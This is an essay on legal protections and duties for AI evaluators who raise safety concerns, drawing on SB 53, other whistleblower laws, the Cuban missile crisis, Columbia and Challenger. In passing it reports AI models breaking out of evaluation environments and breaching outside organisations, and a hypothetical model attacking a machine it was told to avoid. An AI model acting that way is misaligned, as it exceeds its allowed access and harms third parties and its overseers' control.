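The SEC can discipline lawyers because it can bar them from certain legal work. No one has that power over the evaluator, because she needs no licence to evaluate models. She could leave the ACM and keep working, losing only member benefits such as a magazine subscription and conference discounts. The national council that writes American engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it.

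The kind of agreement Davis describes can work without licences, but licences make it easier to trust because each engineer knows the others could lose theirs for breaking it. AI evaluators could write a code now, but a company in a hurry could hire people who hadn't signed it.

Legislators could avoid this problem by attaching a duty to a task. They could require whoever signs a developer's safety report, regardless of degree or membership, to tell the board about any serious result that management has left unexplained. Part 205 already does this in part, because it binds lawyers only when they do securities work. California's AI law and the EU's both place their reporting duties on companies and create no such duty for individuals.

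The evaluator does have one modest legal duty to speak. Under the common law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, an employee must make a reasonable effort to give her employer facts that matter to her work. The four runs are such facts, so hiding them would have breached this duty. Telling her manager probably fulfills it, at least if she has no reason to think he is keeping the runs from the company. Only the employer can enforce the duty, and an employer that didn't want the news is unlikely to sue her for withholding it.

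A stronger duty to report could also weaken an evaluator's protection against retaliation. Some American court decisions have made it harder for federal employees to prove retaliation when they disclosed wrongdoing as part of their ordinary duties, which lawyers call "duty speech". A statement on Capitol Releases describes a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would let these employees use the same test as other government whistleblowers, who have to show only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Reporting problems is part of an evaluator's job, so any law that required it would need to make clear that evaluators keep their protection.

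### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect an employee who reports that her employer has broken the law. Releasing a model after too few tests isn't in itself illegal, so if the evaluator told a regulator about the four runs and her company fired her, many of these laws would not help her. The current and former AI company employees who signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter complained about this gap.

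*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

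The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has long protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. A similar protection for federal contractors' employees might cover some staff at AI companies with government contracts. Other private employees generally get federal protection only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

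### California's SB 53

California closed part of the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Its main protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. Under the text on FindLaw, her employer may not punish her, or use a contract to stop her, when she discloses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. She may tell:

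- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- someone with authority over her; or
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

She may run into trouble with the definition of catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

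A model attacking the wrong machine on its own initiative is the kind of behavior that counts, but she can't tell from four runs on a closed network whether the damage could exceed $1 billion. A fault that could do $2 million of damage would not qualify. LawAI worries that employees who can't calculate the harm will stay silent, and points out that, as the law is worded, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough.

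The evaluator has a better chance of protection if the company has broken SB 53. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. An employee who reasonably believes the company has broken these rules can report it without showing how many people could die. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach to a government agency, including one who isn't a "covered employee" under SB 53. If the company's framework included a test that her manager skipped, the evaluator could report that. But he says the model passed every test company policy requires, and if he is right, she has no breach to report.

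SB 53 does not protect contractors, which LawAI considers a serious omission because developers often hire outsiders to test their models. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. LawAI doubts that the law's term "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

If the company retaliates, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI compares with a maximum of $1 million for other violations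 of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue, but losing a lawsuit could cost it far more.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation and what it has done. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report. If the evaluator's company is large enough, her report of the four runs can reach the board without her manager's help.

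She may use the channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* to believe it. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed, suffer retaliation and still have no claim under SB 53. The law does not expressly forbid the company from working out who wrote a report, which may not be difficult when only a few people ran the tests.

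An early draft from the California Legislature (2025) would have let any employee use the internal reporting channel, and its analysis of another version also mentions protection for contractors. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late concessions limited coverage to select safety staff and to extreme risks. The newspaper's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that an amendment weakened the bill in late August 2025 and that dozens of further changes had weakened it again by 5 September. The changes followed discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he could not recall many of the details.

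The narrowing matters most to people outside safety teams, like the payroll engineer who read the logs. He could report a breach of SB 53, but the law would not protect him if he warned the attorney general about a catastrophic risk that broke no law. The evaluator's own position is better than "illusion" suggests. LawAI expects most employees whose work relates to AI safety to count as covered, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people in the early draft to 50.

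### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois protect employees in every industry, and neither state sets a threshold of 50 casualties. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
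| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying a supervisor first | Reinstatement, back pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, but not genuinely independent contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor, officer or director, or a government agency | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in further damages, and a $10,000 penalty |
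| EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work | A breach of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer must prove that it had other grounds |

An evaluator in New York would be better protected than her colleague in San Francisco. She would have to reasonably believe there was a substantial and specific danger, but she would not have to estimate casualties. Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a practice she reasonably believes is dangerous, which could cover a refusal to sign the release. Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws mostly protect reports of broken laws and name New York as the only exception, but Illinois became another in January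 2025, when it amended its act to cover dangers too. When New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, section 740 will also protect employees who report breaches of it.

The EU directive covers only breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate serious risks to the public. A provider that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report the breach. Lawmakers can narrow the gap without changing whistleblower law by making it an offence to handle a danger carelessly.

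Of these laws, only the directive expressly protects employees who go public. It protects them if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This may not help someone in California much, because she would have to bring any claim under the law of an EU member state.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI workers in May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial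 and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

For that last clause to cover her case, the evaluator would need to reasonably believe that the four runs revealed a substantial and specific danger and that two more weeks of testing was part of an appropriate response. She would not need to find a broken law or estimate how many people might die. Her manager might answer that a danger nobody can explain isn't specific. Sayidali and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

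The bill would protect her if she reported to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement or any member of Congress. It would also protect a report to her supervisor, or to anyone else in the company who she reasonably believes has the authority to deal with it. It would not protect a report to a newspaper.

If her company fired her, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements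 discourages people from going to the federal government. It also reports that 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it.

The bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to fast-track the bill itself by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects.

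Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is a House bill on the most powerful AI systems. It would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That might put SB 53's employee provisions at risk, though probably not general whistleblower laws like New York's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less stringent than the federal rules.

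If Congress does not pass Grassley's bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

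## When staff press for more information

The evaluator's request for more exercises ought to be easy to grant, since leadership would still make the decision afterwards. But leaders do refuse such requests, sometimes for respectable reasons, and staff sometimes lose the argument because they never explain the consequences of a refusal. Both happened in Washington in September 1962, when officials cut back spy flights over Cuba just as Soviet nuclear missiles were arriving there.

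### The photo gap

From the spring of 1962, the CIA photographed Cuba about twice a month with the U-2, a delicate plane that flew at about 70,000 feet. On 29 August a U-2 photographed eight construction sites for the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. An SA-2 had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960, so every flight over Cuba would soon put a plane and its pilot at risk.

John McCone, the CIA's director, thought the SA-2s were in Cuba to stop American planes from photographing something worse. He had been warning President Kennedy and his advisers since August that Moscow might put nuclear missiles there. Nearly everyone else, including the CIA's analysts, believed the SA-2s were there to defend Cuba. Moscow had already given the same weapon to other allies.

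McCone left Washington on 23 August to get married, and spent most of September on the French Riviera. From there he sent his deputy, Lieutenant General Marshall Carter, messages that became known as the honeymoon cables. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on them lists five. On 7 September McCone urged frequent flights and reported a "hunch" about missiles that could hit the southeastern United States. On 16 September he warned that the CIA might fail to detect such missiles if Cuba's defences kept the U-2 out. Carter replied that the analysts had considered this and still thought Moscow would not take the risk.

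According to *John McCone*, a CIA biography by agency historian David Robarge, Carter showed only the first cable to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. Carter passed the rest to the CIA's chief estimator because they repeated an old argument and contained no new evidence.

Meanwhile, one U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and China had brought down another, flown by a pilot from Taiwan, on 8 September. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who was trying to negotiate over Berlin, did not want a third incident. On 10 September, through Bundy's office, he asked the CIA how important the Cuban flights were, how much it would lose by photographing the island only from off the coast, and whether anyone involved wanted to provoke an incident. Carter, in *Carter diary entry, September 10*, called the last question "engaging".

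It was a fair question, though, because in August McCone had suggested faking a provocation against the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. When someone who wants an invasion asks for flights that might start one, his listeners will wonder whether the photographs are his real reason. An evaluator who has already argued for cancelling a release has the same problem when she asks for more tests. She can reduce it by saying in advance which results would convince her that the model is safe.

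Rusk, Bundy, Carter and several others met that evening. The CIA had one flight left for September and wanted to fly it partly along the coast of Cuba and partly over the island. Rusk objected to combining the two. He argued that if the plane came down in Cuba, the United States would find it harder to defend its right to fly over international waters nearby. The group replaced the single flight with four shorter ones. Two would stay off the coast, one would cover the Isle of Pines and one would cross the eastern end of Cuba.

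*The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, reports that the agency's experts warned that offshore flights would probably miss the interior. Rusk reportedly suggested trying them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, had wanted to keep the overflights but went along. James Reber, who chaired the committee that chose the U-2's targets, later said that "good intelligence officers just listen" when men of such rank plan flight paths.

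The new plan took almost a month to fly. The CIA launched a U-2 only when forecasters expected less than 25 per cent cloud over its targets, and this was hurricane season. The four short flights each needed a clear spell over a different part of Cuba, whereas one long flight would have needed only one. Between 5 and 26 September the CIA flew just one mission, on the 17th, and cloud obscured its targets. The CIA completed the fourth flight on 7 October.

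Soviet missile equipment had reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September. No American plane had photographed that area since 29 August.

In *Memorandum from McCone, February 27* (1963), McCone circulated a background paper that blamed the delay solely on the weather. But four months earlier, in *Memorandum for Mr. McCone from H. Knoche* (1962), Knoche had told him that nobody flew on some days in late September and early October when the weather was good enough. On those days, the skies were clear only outside the places the CIA had permission to photograph.

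The meeting may not deserve all the blame. According to the paper McCone circulated, the CIA had asked on 10 September for a flight over central and eastern Cuba. That flight would have missed San Cristóbal even if Rusk had approved it unchanged. Knoche describes a broader request for coverage of every SA-2 site that did not yet seem to be working, which would have included the west. On either account, the four small flights delayed anything more ambitious, because the president wanted the CIA to finish the approved flights before asking for others.

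When McCone came home, he learned how little the CIA had photographed. At a meeting chaired by Robert Kennedy on 4 October, he objected strongly to the restrictions, and the others disputed whether there had been any. They were partly right, because nobody had forbidden overflights in writing. But as Holland explains, Rusk and Bundy had made it clear they would reject certain flights, so the CIA had stopped proposing them. Bundy could later say that the president had approved every flight anyone had requested. This is a good reason for the evaluator to put her request in writing even when she knows her manager will refuse it.

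On 9 October the group finally recommended one short flight over western Cuba, and Kennedy approved it. Bad weather delayed it until the 14th, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next day analysts found medium-range ballistic missiles in the photographs.

The route included San Cristóbal because a Cuban agent and several refugees had reported suspicious activity there. Sam Halpern, a CIA officer who worked on those reports, had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to press for photographs of the area. He feared that the White House would discount a request from the CIA.

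Historians disagree about how much the lost month mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a leading scholar of the crisis, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland thinks it is more useful to ask what would have happened if the CIA had found them a little later. By 20 October the CIA judged that the most advanced site might be ready to fire. If another storm had delayed Heyser's flight by a week, Kennedy would have had to choose a response with missiles already aimed at American cities.

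### What nobody told Rusk

In March 1963 McCone was about to testify to a Senate committee about the affair. He telephoned U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, to ask what the department disliked about his own report on it. Johnson said the report made Rusk look as if he had wanted a delay. In fact everyone had agreed to Rusk's suggestion, and nobody had pointed out, then or later, that it would slow things down.

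*Memorandum from U. Alexis Johnson to Rusk, March 13* records McCone's reply that it was fair for Rusk to say that "no one at the September 10 meeting warned him" that insisting on four flights might cause a delay.

Johnson worked for Rusk and was writing to him, so he had every reason to get this concession on paper. But it fits what others remembered of the meeting. The experts had warned Rusk that he would see less of the interior, but nobody seems to have warned him how long the flights might take, although the CIA's people knew the 25 per cent rule and what Caribbean weather is like in September. Rusk may well have thought he was being generous, because he had turned one flight into four.

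Somebody needed to tell him that each flight would have to wait for its own clear day, that the whole programme might take a month, and that nobody would see western Cuba in the meantime. He might still have insisted on four flights, but he would have known the consequences.

McCone preferred to blame the "climate" in Washington, which he said was hostile to U-2 flights. Johnson told him he was exaggerating, and that people would have seen the risk differently if anyone had clearly raised a suspicion of missiles. McCone had raised that suspicion with the president in August, and again in the cables that Carter kept from Bundy.

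Carter's defence was that the White House wanted as little noise about Cuba as possible, so pressing for more flights was pointless. McCone thought Carter should have fought Rusk harder. On 19 September Carter did tell a meeting of intelligence chiefs that if they stopped collecting, the president "would never know when the point of decision was reached." The next day he asked for a reconsideration, and Rusk put him off. His argument was good, but he made it nine days late, and first to people who could not overrule Rusk.

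A technical employee who asks for information and is refused still has a duty to tell leadership what it will not know and for how long. The evaluator's manager says that monitoring will catch anything odd after the release. She should tell him that monitoring can catch this fault only after the model has attacked a customer's machine. He may have already thought of that, but telling him takes only a minute.

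She should also avoid limiting her request to what she thinks he will accept. If staff ask only for what they expect to get, they make a decision that belongs to leadership, and leadership may never find out. McCone had come to this view by early 1963. The CIA biography quotes him instructing Carter that the agency should not let its opinion of the policy consequences control what it asked to collect, since other people had the responsibility and authority for policy.

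### What being right did for McCone

McCone had predicted the missiles when nearly everybody else dismissed the idea. Holland argues that the Kennedys resented him for having been right, for constantly reminding people of it, and for knowing an embarrassing secret about the missing photographs. On 4 March 1963, after a newspaper column mentioned the gap, the president called him "a real bastard" on a White House recording. Three days later Evans (1963), in *Kennedy Democrats Become Uneasy About CIA's McCone*, reported that unease about McCone was spreading in the president's party.

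He had not even been disloyal. He told Congress that earlier photographs would probably not have been conclusive, which was the administration's line.

Other things caused friction too. McCone kept up a hard line on Cuba after the crisis, quarrelled with the defense secretary over the Soviet withdrawal, and was a Republican in a Democratic administration. In *John McCone As Director of Central Intelligence 1961–1965*, a review of Robarge's biography, Peake describes a warmer relationship, in which McCone won Kennedy's trust by telling him unwelcome truths and was closer to Kennedy than to his successor, Lyndon Johnson. Being right seems to have made McCone somewhat less liked, but he kept his job until 1965.

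He was also a rich man near the top of the government. An evaluator three levels below the executive who approves releases has less protection if her manager comes to resent her, and she can't count on good test results to restore his goodwill.

### The wing of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam the size of a suitcase broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but the footage didn't show whether the wing was damaged. Military satellites or telescopes might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit.

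The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three separate requests for such images:

- Bob Page, who led the group that analysed the launch film, asked a shuttle manager on 17 January.
- Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned another on 21 January, on behalf of his engineers.
- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his own manager the same day.

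On 22 January two shuttle managers contacted the Defense Department, which began looking into what it could do. Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, heard about this and asked who had a "requirement" for the pictures. Nobody she asked claimed to have one. She did not ask the team assessing the damage, and she had the request cancelled.

When Rocha heard that management had declined, he wrote an email calling the answer "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with his manager, he would defer to management's judgement.

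His team had to estimate the damage without pictures, using a computer model designed for much smaller debris. On 24 January the team told managers that it saw no threat to the flight, though this conclusion rested on some very uncertain assumptions. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The board concluded that the foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. It thought that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Managers had required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. They also would not order the images until the engineers had proved the danger, which the engineers could not do without the images.

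Ham had told a meeting on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. If that was true, pictures of the wing could not have helped the crew, but nobody had checked whether it was. The board asked NASA to work out what might have been possible, and concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have reached the crew in time if NASA had discovered the damage early and almost everything had gone right. A leader who refuses to look on the grounds that nothing can be done is making a technical claim, and staff may ask her to test it.

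Rocha took the first two steps open to him and stopped. His unsent email would have stated the danger far more plainly than anything the senior managers had heard. NASA later created a formal procedure for dissent, but he could have sent the email without one. If an engineer ever has a duty to press for information, Rocha had one on 22 January. The question was urgent, his team was responsible for answering it, and the managers who had refused his request did not understand why he was asking.

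### Good news

People who ask for a closer look usually expect bad news, but they can be wrong. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Democrats used this "missile gap" to their advantage in the 1960 election. Absher (2009), a former CIA analyst, says in *Mind-Sets and Missiles*, his account of the Cuban crisis, that the US Air Force used inflated estimates of Soviet strength to defend its budget. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, contradicted those estimates, but his reports did not get the credit they deserved until the first American spy satellites confirmed them.

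The missile gap was in America's favour. The satellites removed a reason to race, but the United States went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

The evaluator's manager is in a hurry because he thinks a rival is about to launch. Somebody could also check whether that is true.

### What a test is worth

Whether the evaluator should get her two weeks depends partly on how likely the model is to have a flaw. In an invented example, the release is worth 100 to the company and its customers, and a flaw that reaches customers does 1,000 of damage. Testing costs 10, including the delay. It catches 80 per cent of flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds a flaw, the company cancels the release and gets nothing.

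Write *p* for the chance of a flaw. If the company releases the model now, it can expect

100 − 1,000*p*.

If it tests first, it pays 10 whatever happens. It loses the 100 from the release whenever the test catches a flaw, which happens with probability 0.8*p*. It suffers the 1,000 of damage whenever the test misses one, with probability 0.2*p*. It can therefore expect

100 − 10 − 80*p* − 200*p* = 90 − 280*p*.

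| Chance of a flaw | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 87.2 |
| 1.4% | about 86 | about 86 |
| 5% | 50 | 76 |
| 20% | −100 | 34 |

At a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the test raises the expected value from 50 to 76. At 1 per cent, it lowers it from 90 to 87.2. The two choices are equal when 720*p* = 10, or about 1.4 per cent. (If the chance is above about 32 per cent, the company should skip the test as well and simply cancel.)

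Suppose that before the test is run, the evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and her manager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. By their own estimates, she is right to ask for the test and he is right to refuse it, and neither needs to be reckless or timid. They can keep arguing about how much the company cares about safety without ever discussing their actual disagreement, which is about how likely the flaw is.

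The break-even figure lets them have a more useful argument. She can ask him whether he would bet, at 71 to 1, that the model is sound. They can also discuss how much the four runs should raise his estimate of the chance that it is flawed. If he began at 1 per cent, and a flawed model is five times as likely as a sound one to produce runs like those, he should now be at almost 5 per cent. Even if a flawed model is only one and a half times as likely to produce them, he should be just above break-even. The important question is therefore whether badly worded instructions could easily have produced the four runs. She might partly answer that in an afternoon by rewriting one exercise and running it again.

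The same arithmetic limits how long she can keep asking. If the chance of a flaw is 5 per cent before the test and the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and another round on the same terms is no longer worth running. This partly answers the worry that an evaluator can postpone a release forever by always asking for one more test. She can keep asking only if she has a new kind of test or new evidence.

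Break-even also depends on other numbers, some of which the manager may know better than she does. If the delay costs 40 and not 10, break-even rises to about 5.6 per cent. If the test wrongly fails one sound model in ten, break-even roughly doubles, to 2.7 per cent. But if a flaw could do 10,000 of damage, break-even falls to about one in 800, and few people would be confident enough to refuse.

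That was the situation in Cuba. The CIA's analysts thought missiles unlikely, which was reasonable on the evidence they had. (McCone's reasoning was partly mistaken, because the Soviets had brought the SA-2s to protect the missiles from air attack, not to hide them.) Holland quotes Cynthia Grabo, who wrote about intelligence warning, as saying that the analysts' views on the likelihood of missiles should not have mattered, so long as they collected the data that would settle the question. Likelihood always matters, but when the possible surprise is a nuclear base 90 miles from Florida, even a sceptic's estimate is high enough to justify a good deal of searching.

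### When looking does harm

These calculations assume that the test uses money and time but does no other damage. Rusk would not have accepted that assumption about a U-2 flight. At the meeting on 9 October, a CIA colonel put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at 1 in 6. A lost plane could mean a dead pilot, an international outcry and pressure at home for an invasion, all before anyone knew whether there was anything to find. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, when the missiles were no longer a secret, an SA-2 anti-aircraft missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Some of the president's advisers wanted to bomb the site that fired it.

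According to Knoche, the CIA proposed doing part of the job more safely by sending a pilotless drone over an SA-2 site to learn whether its radar was working. The drone would have taken about six weeks to prepare, so officials decided they could not wait and sent a U-2.

Testing an AI model can also do harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the same month also began during an evaluation. The people running these tests wanted to find out what the models could do before anyone got hurt, but some of the harm fell on outsiders. This is harder to justify than the risk to a U-2 pilot, who knew the danger he faced.

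Any harm the test might do belongs in the calculation with the other costs. If the evaluator's test has a 1 in 100 chance of doing 1,000 of damage, its expected cost rises from 10 to 20 and break-even doubles to 2.8 per cent. She would still want the test at 5 per cent. But she ought to take the risk seriously, because she wants to study a model attacking a machine it was instructed to leave alone. If her closed network has a gap, the next machine it attacks may belong to somebody else. Before she asks for two weeks of further exercises, she should ask a colleague who did not build the network to check that it is closed.

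## When staff press for restraint

The evaluator also wants the company to hold Monday's release until she can explain the four runs. More exercises would require her manager to give up some computer time, but a delay would make him miss his launch date and reverse a decision he has already made.

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol asked for a delay. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, asked the American government not to use them on Japan without warning. Leadership overruled both groups. Useful questions in each case are what the staff knew, whom they told, how they were overruled, what else they could have done, and whether it would have worked.

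### What the engineers knew

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Thiokol's booster rockets. From December 1982 NASA classed these seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that hot gas had damaged O-rings on several flights. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint six times in a row.

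On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F. When Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters from that flight, he found jet-black grease between the rings, which meant gas had got past the first one. He thought the cold had stiffened the rubber. A ring had a fraction of a second to move into place and seal the joint, and he compared using a cold one to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

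Boisjoly's evidence had gaps. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. He answered that the grease from the cold flight was blacker and went further round the joint, but he was relying on his own inspection of two flights. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved in the cold. NASA could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't.

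### The private caucus

At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. After the engineers presented their charts, Robert Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that with a 53°F limit, NASA might have to wait until April. He was exaggerating, since two days earlier the forecast had been for the mid-sixties.

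Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, but Thiokol's people talked privately for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they needed to make a management decision. About ten engineers were there, but by Boisjoly's account only he and Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the grease, but each man stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them.

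Mason had evidence too. Engineers had cut large pieces out of O-rings to see when they would stop sealing, and the results suggested a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen on any flight. The managers also expected the second ring to hold if the first one failed. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without the engineers, and Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching.

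Lund's own explanation is less dramatic than the remark about hats. He said that Hardy's reaction made him wonder what he had missed.

### What else the engineers could have done

When Kilminster finished, Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed. Hardy and Mulloy remembered that nobody spoke. Boisjoly said nobody had polled him. Both accounts may be true, since people can easily leave a question for somebody else to answer when it is put to a whole conference call.

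Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He had made his case, so he saw no point in doing more. But the managers he deferred to were only advising NASA. The officials responsible for the launch were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters. Neither knew that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

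Reinartz had decided not to tell Aldrich, although his deputy had urged him to. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might delay the ships that recovered the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, had argued for a delay during the caucus and again after it. NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. He overheard part of the call to Aldrich while delivering Kilminster's signed recommendation.

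Lund had the best chance of stopping the launch. Hardy had just said in front of everyone that he would not overrule the contractor, so Lund only had to repeat his recommendation not to launch.

It is harder to say whether a call to Aldrich would have worked. The commission thought that the people in charge were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts, and the launch director, Gene Thomas, said much the same. But both were speaking after seven people had died, and hindsight may have shaped what they said. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, also said that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Yet he admitted hearing at five on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against launching below 53°F. He did nothing because Reinartz told him that they had settled the matter, and because he saw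 Kilminster's signature. So an engineer who reached Aldrich would have had to tell him that the engineers still opposed the launch.

A second contractor had doubts that morning and expressed them badly. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, who headed its shuttle work, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the nine o'clock meeting, the managers said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk, and the commission agreed that the statement was hard to read as a recommendation against launching. The ice turned out to be harmless. Still, if the evaluator thinks the company should not release the model on Monday, she should say so in those words. Her manager has heard "I can't rule out a problem" before every release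 and may not recognize it as an objection.

### Misconduct or mistake

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the records in 1986 and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* ten years later. Vaughan says she contradicted the commission "in both fact and interpretation", and that the accident came from a mistake, not misconduct.

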